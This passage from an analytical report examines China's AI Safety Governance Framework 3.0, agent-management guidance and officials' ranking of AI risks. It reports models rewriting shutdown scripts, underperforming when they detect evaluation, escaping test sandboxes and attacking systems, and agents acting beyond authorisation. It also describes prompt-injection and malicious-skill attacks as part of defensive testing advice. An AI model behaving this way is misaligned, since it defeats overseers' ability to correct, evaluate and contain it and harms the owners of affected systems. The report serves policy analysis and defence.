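| Cyberattacks | One entry, on attackers who use AI | 3.0 has a group of entries, including attacks that agents start themselves |
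| Agents and robots | No entries of their own | 3.0 has a group for each |
| Supply cut-offs | Chips, software and tools | 3.0 also mentions services |
| AI that improves itself | Not on the list | 3.0 raises it in the preface |

In 2025, Framework 2.0 added a new explanation of how AI could spread weapons knowledge. Modern models learn from enormous collections of text, some of it dangerous, and can also look things up while answering. Framework 2.0 warns that extremist groups could obtain weapons knowledge through this retrieval. The remedy that Sheehan and Singer quote, keeping sensitive weapons data out of the training set, appears in almost the same words in the 2024 text, and it would do little about a model that finds the information online. Foreign analysts often label these passages "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but the 2024 entry covers nuclear, biological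 and chemical weapons and missiles, and doesn't mention radiological weapons.

The derivative class was added in version 2.0, in 2025, as Wen also says. Version 1.0, from 2024, has only two classes, inherent and application. Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as already having the derivative class, with examples such as the electricity use of data centres and students who lose their creativity, but neither example is in that version's list of risks. Version 1.0 did cover upheaval in the social order and uncontrollable AI, as "ethical risks" of using the technology. The new class covers these subjects at greater length and adds others, such as people's emotional dependence on human-like chatbots.

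The discussion of open-weight models is probably the most original part of Version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of publishing weights. They were less impressed by the proposed remedy, which was simply to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread from one model to the next. Version 3.0 explains more specifically that users of an open model can remove or bypass its safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy.

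In the same entry, TC260 criticises closed models because their vendors alone design the safety rules, which outsiders can't easily audit and users can't adjust. The criticism is fair, and it also suits Chinese industry. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* points out that Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models, while leading American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their parameters private.

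The biggest change in 3.0 is its attention to systems that act. Wen calls the separate treatment of agents and robots a structural shift. He argues that people in the internet era projected the real world into cyberspace, whereas an agent's actions in cyberspace now affect the real world. The preface similarly describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

The preface also says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. The worry is that each generation of AI will help to build a better one, faster than the people in charge can manage. The preface raises the possibility that the speed and direction of the technology might exceed human foresight and control, but says only that this needs "attention and vigilance". Still, the 2024 list of risks did not cover the subject at all. Its closest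 entry described AI that, at some unspecified time in the future, copied itself, became self-aware and tried to seize power from humans.

The framework's opening principles have changed in the same direction. Version 1.0 had four, on prudence, agility, combining technical with managerial measures, and international cooperation. The framework now has a fifth, "ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", which requires that AI always remain under human control. In 2024 TC260 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 2026 it had added risks to "human survival and development" and committed to studying common international norms for catastrophic risks.

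The 2024 principles included a commitment to safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests. The opening no longer contains that phrase, but according to OhmyNews, the appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

### Who drafted each version

According to Geopolitechs, TC260 led the first version, with contributions from across the Chinese AI field. CNCERT/CC organised the drafting of the second, and one of its officials explained it to the public. Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgements in version 2.0 list influential technical organisations close to the government, research laboratories and universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Accounts for general readers tend to omit these distinctions. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) credits the drafting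 to "the Chinese government" in collaboration with institutions and companies.

Officials from the two bodies that Xinhua names, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, explained version 3.0 on state television. CNCERT/CC may have kept its role even though the announcement doesn't mention it, since OhmyNews counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies among the drafters. The acknowledgements at the back of the document would show whether CNCERT/CC took part, but not who made the decisions.

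Geopolitechs suggested in 2025 that the CAC, which guides the work, was using the annual update to keep its influence over AI while holding off on new binding rules. That reading was reasonable at the time, but the CAC has since issued rules on companion chatbots.

The intended audience matters too, because a document written for foreigners might be a better guide to China's diplomacy than to its regulation. Sheehan and Singer concluded that 2.0 was meant mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. The first two versions both came with English translations, but the CAC released 2.0 at its own Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, even though the UN General Assembly was only a week away. The first version had also already led to Chinese standards.

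The foreign audience was more obvious with 3.0. Guo cited it when reporters asked him about warnings from American AI researchers, shortly before Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington. The summit probably doesn't explain the release, since all three versions came out during Cybersecurity Week in mid-September or a few days before it. More likely, the foreign ministry used a convenient document that was already available.

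### Models that resisted shutdown and hid their abilities

Version 3.0 illustrates some entries with boxed cases. OhmyNews mentions boxes on social networks built for agents and on "GEO poisoning", in which people plant material online so that chatbots will repeat it. The case most relevant to loss of control accompanies the entry on behaviour that departs from expectations, which TC260 classes as an inherent risk. To complete a task, a model may break rules, acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round security measures. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

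The box describes three kinds of incident. In one, a model that a user had ordered to shut down rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task. In another, a model detected that it was being evaluated and, to get a more favourable result, performed worse or concealed its actions. In the third, models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment, escaped its isolation and broke into real systems outside.

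The box takes all of these incidents from industry reports and names no models or developers, so readers can't tell how often they happen or whether the testers set out to provoke them. Disabling a script is also much easier than defeating engineers who can cut the power. But even rare incidents can cause trouble for a regulator because, as the drafters note, they cast doubt on whether safety evaluations are valid. China relies heavily on such evaluations, including the CAC's filing exam. A model that could recognise the exam might answer its thousand questions acceptably and then behave differently with customers.

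A second box, on cyberattacks, explains how a mistake in a model's reasoning becomes an incident. An agent often has permission to use the network, run programs and change files. If the limits on its behaviour, its isolation and the live monitoring are all too weak, the agent carries out a bad plan directly on real systems. According to the box, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks without help, got past the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks. The corresponding entry describes an agent that, with no criminal involved, forms its own intention to attack because the attack would help it finish a legitimate job. The 2024 entry on cyberattacks instead described AI as a tool used by attackers.

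The classification also puts these cases in a new place. In 2024 it listed uncontrollable AI last, after discrimination and risks to the social order, as something that might happen one day. In 2026 it lists some of the same behaviour, such as acquiring outside resources, as the fourth fault of models, shortly after hallucination. That makes it an engineering problem for developers to deal with now. TC260 still lists the larger fear of AI escaping human control among the derivative risks, and still words it cautiously.

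### Export controls on the same list

TC260 also lists supply chain disruption as an inherent risk, the only one it blames on foreign governments. It accuses certain countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to obstruct development and "maliciously" cut off the global AI supply chain, creating a risk of losing access to chips, software, tools and services.

The entry fits the definition poorly. An export ban is a political decision, and a chip isn't technically defective because China can't buy it. TC260 could reply that dependence on foreign suppliers is a weakness of the computing facilities, and that engineers routinely treat the loss of a supplier as a security risk, alongside backdoors and faulty components. That would justify an entry on dependence, but it doesn't explain why this one covers so much about other countries' motives and so little about how a Chinese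 data centre would fail without foreign suppliers.

OhmyNews considers this the most notable clause in the framework and uses it to contrast the two countries. It argues that the United States sees AI risk as technology escaping human control, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society, with American controls as one of the causes. That contrast is too neat, because the Chinese drafters also singled out models that disable their own shutdown scripts, which is exactly the kind of risk OhmyNews calls American. The drafters evidently hold both fears, and the framework includes both.

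The complaint about exports predates this year's disputes. It has been in the framework since 2024 and has barely changed, but China's own position has. A month after TC260 repeated the complaint, China's commerce ministry proposed its own curbs on AI exports. A foreign customer who lost access to a Chinese model could make the same complaint in much the same words.

### Whether so long a list sets priorities

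A regulator may not know where to start with a list that includes biased algorithms, robot accidents, foreign sanctions and human survival. Sheehan and Singer raised this problem when they asked how the Party ranked the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. The first version had 26. Version 3.0 has 28 in its inherent risks and its entries on agents, robots and cybersecurity alone, not counting the other application risks or the derivative risks.

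The order of the entries doesn't show which risks TC260 considers most important. The inherent risks follow the parts of an AI system, from the model through algorithms and data to the computing facilities. If order meant importance, hallucination would rank above breaking into other people's computers. The wording doesn't settle the matter either. In the fifth principle, TC260 describes agents getting out of control as a 突出 ("prominent") risk, but it uses the same adjective in the entry on supply cut-offs.

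The framework makes innovation the "first priority", as it was in 2024, and preventing risk the "starting point and end goal" of governance. In practice, this means officials should not use any listed risk to hold up the industry without good cause, but it gives them no way to choose between two listed risks.

The framework seems designed to leave the ranking to others. Its scheme grades risks by what a system is for, how capable it is and how widely people use it, so hallucination might be trivial in a game and grave in a hospital. This is a sensible answer to the objection, and it makes the list's breadth useful, since health and transport regulators can each find what they need in it. But it leaves open how much money and expertise the state should devote to rare catastrophes compared with everyday faults, because no hospital or transport ministry will decide that for the country.

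Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an AI safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised", according to Outlook India. If he is right, a catalogue of risks won't show what is distinctive about China's approach, because it records what experts agree on. The framework lists both loss of control and illegal content, which shows that its drafters take loss of control seriously enough to include it, but not that they rank it above illegal content.

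Changes between versions are better evidence, because someone had to decide to make them. Agents had no entry at first but later got their own group, and evasive models moved from the back of the list to the front. CAC staff have also been more selective than the framework. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television that there was still no regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of models' guard rails. All three are practical problems that can be checked, and none is among the larger fears in the preface.

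What the state makes mandatory is the strongest evidence of its priorities. By that measure, illegal content still ranks well above other risks, and Sheehan and Singer expected it to stay there even as interest in weapons and loss of control grew. Agent safety may be gaining priority, since China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on it, which Tse says would be the first in the world.

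## What do the cybersecurity bodies tell organisations to do about AI risk?

Framework 3.0 lists countermeasures for each class of risk and gives separate guidelines for people who develop models, deploy applications, run them or use them. State television summarised its advice as saying that companies should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal. Very little of this is compulsory. The maker of a low-risk product, such as a spelling checker, could safely skip most of the measures, so TC260 recommends grading the risk first and choosing measures that fit the grade.

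### How to grade a payment agent

The grading principles date from version 2.0 of the framework, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260's criteria for grading are use, intelligence and scale. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 has five levels of risk and detailed rules for each industry.

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to make payments. The use is sensitive because a mistaken transfer loses money that the bank may not recover. The level of intelligence depends on how much the agent decides. An agent that fills in a payment form for a clerk to send is less risky than one that reads an invoice, judges it genuine and pays it. The scale could range from ten employees in one branch to all the bank's customers.

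At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Jeff Wu, a research engineer at the American developer Anthropic, gave a good reason to count scale separately. He said human drivers are dangerous but don't all steer at pedestrians at the same moment, whereas one update to the software in many cars could cause failures everywhere within a very short time (香港01, *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路*, 2026). A thousand copies of the bank's agent could likewise misread the same forged invoice in the same way.

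An agent with full payment rights and many customers probably belongs near the top of TC260's five levels, although its exact grade would depend on the rules for finance. A law firm's guide for companies, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）* (2026), offers a more definite answer. Its four levels are the lawyers' own suggestion and have no official standing:

| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
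|---|---|---|
| L1 | Read, but change nothing | Summarising internal documents |
| L2 | Prepare work that a person submits | Drafting an email or an internal report |
| L3 | Use several internal systems or sensitive data | Handling customers' orders and personal details |
| L4 | Seriously affect money, legal rights or safety | Paying automatically |

The lawyers' levels don't depend on scale, so the ten-person pilot is L4 from its first day. TC260's approach might give the pilot a lower grade than the national service. The lawyers' version seems safer for the bank, because a single wrong transfer can be very large. Scale matters more to a regulator who has to decide which of several thousand agents to inspect.

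For L3 and L4 agents, the lawyers recommend stricter approval, testing before launch and continuous monitoring. In high-risk cases, the company should also attack its own agent. Testers hide an instruction in a web page or document and see whether the agent obeys it and leaks data. They also check whether the agent calls tools it has no permission to use, repeats a failed task until it overloads the system, or bypasses a restriction because someone described the goal badly. A high-risk agent shouldn't go live until its faults are fixed.

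### Managing an agent like an employee

The second appendix to Framework 3.0 sets out a scheme for managing agents throughout their life cycle. OhmyNews compares it to personnel management, in which the organisation hires the agent, delegates powers to it, approves its important decisions and processes its departure. The comparison is helpful, but an agent cannot be held responsible as an employee can.

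The first step is to give each agent its own identity. The bank should be able to tell its payment agent from the agent that answers customers' questions, and should record the user, department or process each one acts for. Mondaq's lawyers also advise against letting several agents share a powerful account. If three agents use one login and money disappears, the bank can't tell which one sent it.

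China has already published a standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, and according to OhmyNews the framework builds on it to cover the rest of the agent's life cycle. GB/Z marks a guiding technical document, which Chinese standards authorities use for technology that is still changing. The bank can therefore use a different identity scheme without breaking any rule.

The CAC has wider plans for identifying AI agents. On 8 May 2026, it and other departments issued a policy document, known as opinions, on agents. The first part of Mondaq's guide treats the opinions as a sign of where regulation is going. Huxiu's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026) explains that they propose exploring a registration platform, digital identities and declarations of what each agent can do. The opinions also state that an agent's actions must not exceed what its user authorised.

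Least privilege, the second step, means giving the agent only the access its task requires. Huxiu describes a way to write this into software. Each authorisation records on whose behalf the agent acts, how much it may spend and when the permission expires. The bank could let its agent pay invoices from listed suppliers, up to 200,000 yuan in total, until Friday. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the second one can only receive a share of what the first one has:

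permissions of the second agent ⊆ permissions of the first

Without that rule, a chain of agents can give someone powers that nobody meant to grant. Mondaq's lawyers describe an administrator's agent that keeps a login credential in its memory. An ordinary employee who has no right to open accounts later gets the same agent to use the credential to open an unauthorised one.

Third, a person has to approve high-risk actions. The lawyers suggest checking low-risk work afterwards, asking for confirmation at key points in medium-risk work, and requiring prior approval for anything dangerous or irreversible. For these last actions, the company can also require two reviewers or have a person carry out the action. The bank might let the agent pay a regular electricity bill on its own but hold any payment to a new account until an employee has approved it.

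The bank could train the model to ask permission, but Huxiu calls this a soft constraint because the model might not ask. A firmer check is separate software between the agent and its tools that examines every call, confirms the agent's identity and permissions, and blocks or delays anything suspicious. This software would still work on a model that had learned to deceive its evaluators, provided the model couldn't alter it.

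Human approval can fail because the agent can mislead the human. In one of the lawyers' examples, an attacker feeds a finance assistant a forged invoice, the assistant recommends an "urgent payment", and a manager who trusts its explanation approves the transfer. The records then show a proper decision by an authorised person. Employees who approve hundreds of requests a day may also stop reading them. The lawyers therefore recommend auditing approvals and monitoring, among other figures, how often people refuse. If the bank's reviewers never refuse a request, the approval step probably offers no protection.

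Logging lets the bank reconstruct what happened. For permissions that change during a task, the lawyers would record who granted each one, why, when, for how long and how the bank can revoke it. They would also log the agent's use of tools. These records help engineers find faults, and they matter in court, where a company that can't show who authorised a payment may have to pay for it. Logs that accumulate customers' data are also a risk, so they need limits on access and storage.

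When the bank retires the agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and shut down any processes the agent left running. These steps are easy to forget, and an abandoned agent with a valid credential may still be connected to the payment system. An attacker who finds it can use permissions the bank thinks it has withdrawn.

### The sandbox and its promise of leniency

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product under supervision while the authorities relax some rules or penalties. (Engineers use the same word for the isolated test environments that some models have broken out of.) TC260's framework recommends sandboxes in its first principle, as a way to allow for mistakes in new technology and correct them, and has a section on making them "flexible, dynamic, and controllable". Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, told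 state television that China was already using sandbox supervision for AI.

OhmyNews reports that the proposed sandbox has entry criteria for each sector and conditions for exempting participants from liability. The exemption would be the main attraction for a bank, but TC260 can only recommend it. A regulator that can fine the bank could agree not to if the bank stayed within agreed limits and reported failures promptly, but a customer might still be able to sue over a lost deposit. Before giving the agent access to real accounts, the bank would need written confirmation of which regulator was making the promise and which kinds of liability it covered.

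### The OpenClaw warnings

People adopted the AI agent OpenClaw before their employers had any such scheme. CNCERT/CC issued a notice about the program in March 2026, then in June advised keeping a list of approved add-ons, or "skills".

On 1 September, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, told a press conference that programs like OpenClaw cause concern because they have system-level access. They can execute commands and reach files and tools across networks, and many of their skills have security problems. Global Times quotes her as saying that an agent taken over by an attacker would turn from a helpful assistant into a covert accomplice. The attacker could use it to break into networks and steal information.

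Skills are dangerous because the user sees only the result. Mondaq's lawyers give the example of a malicious server that poses as an ordinary email tool. It sends every message correctly but secretly copies each one to the attacker. The agent has done what the user asked, so the user has no reason to complain.

An agent with full access to someone's computer also defeats the first two steps of TC260's scheme. If it works through its user's accounts, it has no separate identity and has all the user's permissions. CNCERT/CC's list of approved skills would reduce the danger but not remove it, because an approved skill can still act on a hidden instruction in an email. The list also helps only if the company knows the agent exists. Mondaq's lawyers would start with an inventory that includes agents employees have set up for themselves. OpenClaw is most likely to reach an office laptop this way.

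The warnings came amid reports of accidents with agents, which according to 香港01 have been fairly common since early 2026. In the cases it reported, agents changed system permissions in the middle of the night, used a company's servers to mine cryptocurrency without telling its engineers, and emptied the personal mailbox of someone in charge of safety. 香港01 doesn't name the programs involved, so these cases can't be attributed to OpenClaw.

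It is harder to tell whether the warnings changed anything, because neither CNCERT/CC's notices nor Wang's remarks show what any institution did next. The CAC still used OpenClaw as its example six months after the first notice, which suggests that the problem had not gone away. Organisations didn't necessarily ignore the advice, since many could have banned the program while others were discovering it. Better evidence would be an employer's order to staff, or a count of installations on office computers before and after March.

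### Testing AI as a defender

The authorities are also testing whether AI can protect networks. Zerkalo.az, an Azerbaijani news site, reports that in national trials, 251 teams from 151 organisations searched for software vulnerabilities, detected attacks, analysed security logs and looked for suspicious activity by AI agents. The trials address the lag in defence that the framework warns about.

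The last task matters most for the management of agents. A bank's payment agent may make thousands of tool calls a day, far more than its staff can read, so another AI system may have to pick out the unusual ones. In July, Yang Xiaofang, a specialist in agent security at Alibaba, told the Shanghai conference that companies needed to start analysing how agents behave, because an agent changes in use and a single check isn't enough. 香港01 reported her remarks as a recommendation, which suggests many companies weren't yet doing this analysis.

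The attendance figures show that Chinese organisations are interested in AI defence. To show that it works, the organisers would have to publish how many attacks each team missed, how many false alarms it raised and how much help its AI needed from people. False alarms are particularly important for a bank, which would soon switch off a system that blocked one legitimate payment in a hundred.

### What is voluntary, and who follows it

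The recommended measures are at different stages on the way from advice to obligation.

| Measure | Document | Force at present |
|---|---|---|
| Risk grading, agent management, sandbox | Framework 3.0 | Voluntary |
| Approved lists of skills | CNCERT/CC advisory, June 2026 | Voluntary |
| Agent registration and limits on what agents do | Opinions of May 2026 | Policy direction from the CAC and other departments |
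| Agent identity | GB/Z 185-2026 | National guidance, voluntary |
| Secure behaviour of agents | T/SIA065-2025 | Software industry standard, voluntary |
| Agent safety in general | National standard in preparation | Mandatory once it takes effect |

Although the framework is voluntary, Wen Yuheng, the law lecturer, said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators may measure companies by it and that customers would trust companies more if they followed it. The regulatory incentive seems stronger for a bank, because an inspector might ask whether its agents have separate identities, but its customers are unlikely to.

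Standards can also begin with industry. The China Software Industry Association issued T/SIA065-2025, *智能体行为安全要求*, in October 2025, seven months before the CAC's opinions on agents and almost a year before Framework 3.0. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that associations like his could bring users and security companies together to write group standards, some of which might later become industry or national ones. Companies that adopt the voluntary version early would then have some influence over the rules they eventually have to follow, though smaller firms, which can't spare staff for drafting committees, would have less.

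There is little evidence of how many organisations follow this advice. Li said that China had built a three-part assessment system in which companies test themselves, outside firms verify the results, and regulators review some of them and make spot checks. Yet the CAC's Wang Zhiwei made his complaint about missing tests in the same broadcast. Both can be right if the system has been designed but only partly put into practice.

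Chinese specialists outside the CAC also say this work is at an early stage. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, wrote in January in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that defences for AI were still exploratory and that industry urgently needed a systematic guide. Framework 3.0 may have met part of that need since then. Huxiu finds that systems for identifying and authorising agents are taking shape in China, while those for establishing responsibility after an accident are the least mature. Mondaq's lawyers advise most companies to start by finding out which agents they have, rather than attempting a complete system at first.

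## Which AI risks do Chinese officials put first?

Framework 3.0 does not rank AI risks. Three officials spoke publicly about them in the first half of September 2026. Wang Lihong of the CAC began with technical flaws, while Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, began with threats to Party rule. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesman, offered no ranking, but he called for safeguards against AI "getting out of control" one day after criticising "threat narratives". Some of the difference was predictable because the three spoke for institutions with different responsibilities.

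### Wang Lihong's five challenges

Wang spoke on 1 September at the news conference for National Cybersecurity Publicity Week, according to 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The week is a public campaign, and state television carried her remarks, so her audience was ordinary users and the companies adopting AI.

The first challenge she raised was that AI makes mistakes that are hard to trace. A tiny change in the input can produce a wrong answer, and biased data can make a model's output discriminatory. Her concern was partly economic, because these faults keep AI out of workplaces where errors are unacceptable.

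The second challenge, control of models, covered two problems. Global Times reports that Wang said frontier models had become good enough at finding software flaws to overturn the usual logic of network defence. She also cited recent incidents at "several tech giants" in which models under test got past their sandboxes and entered real systems. A model that finds flaws on request is a dangerous tool, but in these incidents the models did something nobody had asked for, and Wang presented that as a loss of control.

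Agents, such as OpenClaw, came third. Under misuse, which came fourth, Wang included illegal content, distorted facts, falling demand for traditional labour, and easier access to risky work in biology and genetics. She treated the last of these as a matter of research ethics and, in the Global Times account, didn't mention weapons.

Her last challenge was "technological hegemony". She complained about export controls, as TC260 does, but added that some countries produce misleading test reports to discredit other countries' models. If the CAC suspects that foreign evaluations are smears, it may be slow to believe one that finds a Chinese model misbehaving, which could matter for loss of control.

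Press accounts of Wang's talk don't mention any remedies. The framework, which came out 13 days later, includes many, and her talk reads like a preview of it. As with the framework, the order of her list doesn't necessarily show what worried her most.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's article appeared on 13 September on the social media account of *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine. 經濟通 reports that it also ran in the magazine's eighth issue of the year. Chen was writing mainly for officials. In David Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he starts with eight points from Xi Jinping's statements on AI, the first of which is that AI is a strategic industry, and only then turns to risks.

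| Place on the list | Wang Lihong, CAC | Chen Yixin, Ministry of State Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical flaws | Political security |
| 2 | Control of models, including their hacking skills | Cyberattack |
| 3 | Agents | Espionage and leaks |
| 4 | Misuse, including illegal content | Foreign technological monopoly |
| 5 | "Technological hegemony" | Strain on law and social governance |
| 6 | | Military use |

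Wang, an official at the CAC, the content regulator, put illegal content fourth, while Chen, the head of an intelligence ministry, put it first. The difference fits their roles, since Wang works in the CAC's cybersecurity bureau and Chen's ministry exists to protect the state and the Party from hostile forces.

Chen wrote that such forces could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours at low cost. He called this a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security", in the translation by China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said people might, for example, believe that Xi had made an announcement he never made, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report.

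Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, when discussing cyberattacks. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) describes a new stage in which AI finds vulnerabilities on an industrial scale, links them into an attack path and fights other AI. Chen's section on espionage covers foreign agencies that use AI to gather data and Chinese users who type sensitive information into foreign products. It also includes OpenClaw, because outsiders could take remote control of a user's device.

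The six risks do not include AI escaping human control. The closest is the fifth, where Chen mentions opaque algorithms and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for an automated decision. In his OpenClaw example, the wrong person controls an agent. Wang also worried about models that nobody controlled.

He therefore first asked officials to uphold the Party's overall leadership, according to Zaobao's report on the six risks. He also wanted closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, laws covering AI from research to use, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. He called for more work on Chinese chips and development software too. Domestic chips would reduce dependence on the United States, but they would not make it easier to stop a model that does not follow instructions.

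### What the foreign ministry rejected

On 14 September reporters asked Guo about three American executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who had called over the weekend for slower development of frontier AI. Guo replied that spreading threat narratives and engaging in "malicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Mint took this to mean that China had dismissed American warnings about AI as "fearmongering".

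That may be a misreading. The Chinese phrase, quoted by 經濟通, is 散播各种威胁叙事, "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", and it doesn't specify whether the supposed threat is AI or China. Amodei had made both arguments. He wanted the industry to slow down, and he supported chip restrictions to keep the United States ahead of China. If, as The New York Times reports, Guo was answering a question about whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, he was probably objecting to the argument about China. But 經濟通's headline refers to "AI threat narratives", and Xinhua's Russian service translated the phrase as whipping up fear.

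The next day, Bloomberg asked the ministry to elaborate and to say how China assessed the risk that AI could help make biological weapons, according to a 观察者网 report carried by Sina. In his reply, reported in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI from getting out of control. He wanted countries to build a global system of governance with the United Nations as the main channel, and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. He does not mention biological weapons or accept the proposal to slow down in either Xinhua's account or the longer one in ETV Bharat.

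Guo's language about control, though addressed to a foreign audience, nearly repeated a sentence Xi had used on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's commentary *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). Xi said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve measures against loss of control, and that AI must always remain under human control. Guo's reply is therefore better evidence that China's top leadership endorses the worry than that Beijing changed its mind in September.

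### Does Beijing now fear uncontrollable AI?

Other evidence besides Xi's speech suggests that it does. Wang described models that had broken out of tests, and TC260's latest framework lists similar behaviour as an existing fault. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, raised the concern even earlier. In 经济日报's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026), published on 8 July, he warned that the risk from agents had grown from "technical faults" to "loss of control over decisions", with consequences nobody could predict.

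In the best-known incident, which came later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI discovered their role on 20 July, according to its incident report, and Zhao and Xi had both spoken by then. The incident didn't create the worry in China, though it may have strengthened it.

It is less clear what officials are worried about, because the Chinese word 失控 ("out of control") can refer to many different problems. Xinhua's July commentary gives biased algorithms, information cocoons and misuse of data as examples of the danger of machines that "think for themselves". All three are familiar problems, and none involves an AI that resists correction. In a People's Daily article of 1 December, Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, lists "system loss of control" among the risks but gives it only a few words.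 The article shows how easily officials can repeat the phrase without explaining it, though a provincial academic's article isn't evidence of what the leadership thinks.

The American warnings in September were far more extreme. ETV Bharat reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. None of the three Chinese officials made a comparable claim in the published accounts. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said in AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) that Beijing sees AI as something like electricity or the car, useful and "ultimately manageable through regulation". The evidence therefore supports only the claim that Chinese officials now accept that an AI agent can do serious harm nobody ordered. They may fear something worse, but these statements don't establish it.

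### Is safety a cover for political control?

Chen's article is the best evidence for the sceptics because it ranks political security first among the risks and Party leadership first among the remedies. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) finds that Chen views AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, goes further in the New York Times report. He expects Beijing to approach AI talks as a rival rather than as a partner in a humanitarian mission, and never to give up political security or control of its data for a safety agreement.

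Gao may well be right about what Beijing would refuse to trade, but Chen's article is weak evidence about the talks. Chen had almost certainly written his article before Amodei's essay came out, since the two were published a day apart. Bloomberg saw no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing, and Chen didn't mention the calls for a slowdown. His list shows that political security has a powerful advocate, but a minister of state security would be expected to write about hostile forces whatever the rest of the government thought.

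Much of the cybersecurity bodies' practical advice would not help censors, which weakens the stronger claim that the language of safety merely serves political control. A rule that a bank's agent may pay only listed suppliers does not suppress political speech, and neither does separating an agent's identity from its user's. Suspicion is more reasonable where powers are broad and their purpose is vague, as with Chen's supervision platform. It could be used to monitor models that escape from tests or users who spread rumours, and which of these he intends is unclear from the accounts of his article.

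### Is hacking the shared fear?

Chen and Wang both list hacking by AI second, which is their clearest point of agreement. Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, said at a forum during Cybersecurity Week that AI-driven attacks had become a key variable for national cybersecurity, according to Xinhua's *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局* (2026). In his answer of 14 September, Guo offered to work with other countries on cyber risks in the age of AI, according to EFE's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026).

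AFP reports that a small team in California recently used AI to build a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and said it could easily compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology hedge fund, told AFP that the effect of unsupervised AI agents on cybersecurity "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns. Tse also thought that incidents serving as "warning shots" had pushed AI up the list of priorities, along with jumps in capability and the automation of AI development.

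Chinese specialists were already alarmed by the models' capabilities when they learned about the break-ins, so the incidents at American laboratories don't fully explain their concern. At the conference where Zhao spoke, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said that Mythos found vulnerabilities about a hundred times faster than before, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Zhou sells defences against such attacks, so his figures need independent support, but his alarm was evidently not a reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

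Washington and Beijing also have less common ground than the two lists suggest. Chen feared that a hostile state would use an American model against Chinese infrastructure. Wang added the risk of a model attacking a system on its own while trying to pass a test. Both governments could gain from warning each other about the second kind of attack. But each sees the other as the threat in the first kind, and neither would want to reveal its own abilities. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University saw the two countries moving towards a shared understanding of the risks, but he told AFP that China also feared the use of "security" to restrict its technology.

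Countries would have to agree on when to warn each other even about a runaway model. At a forum on 24 September, Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua, welcomed the American proposal for an incident channel. According to Zaobao, he added that nobody yet knew how serious an accident had to be before one country should tell another.

These three explanations could all be partly true. On present evidence, the state still puts political security first when it writes binding rules, and its security officials agree most about the danger of hacking with AI. Loss of control has become a real concern for the cybersecurity bodies, mainly because an agent that exceeds its limits can also break into networks.

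### A test case on Tencent's cloud

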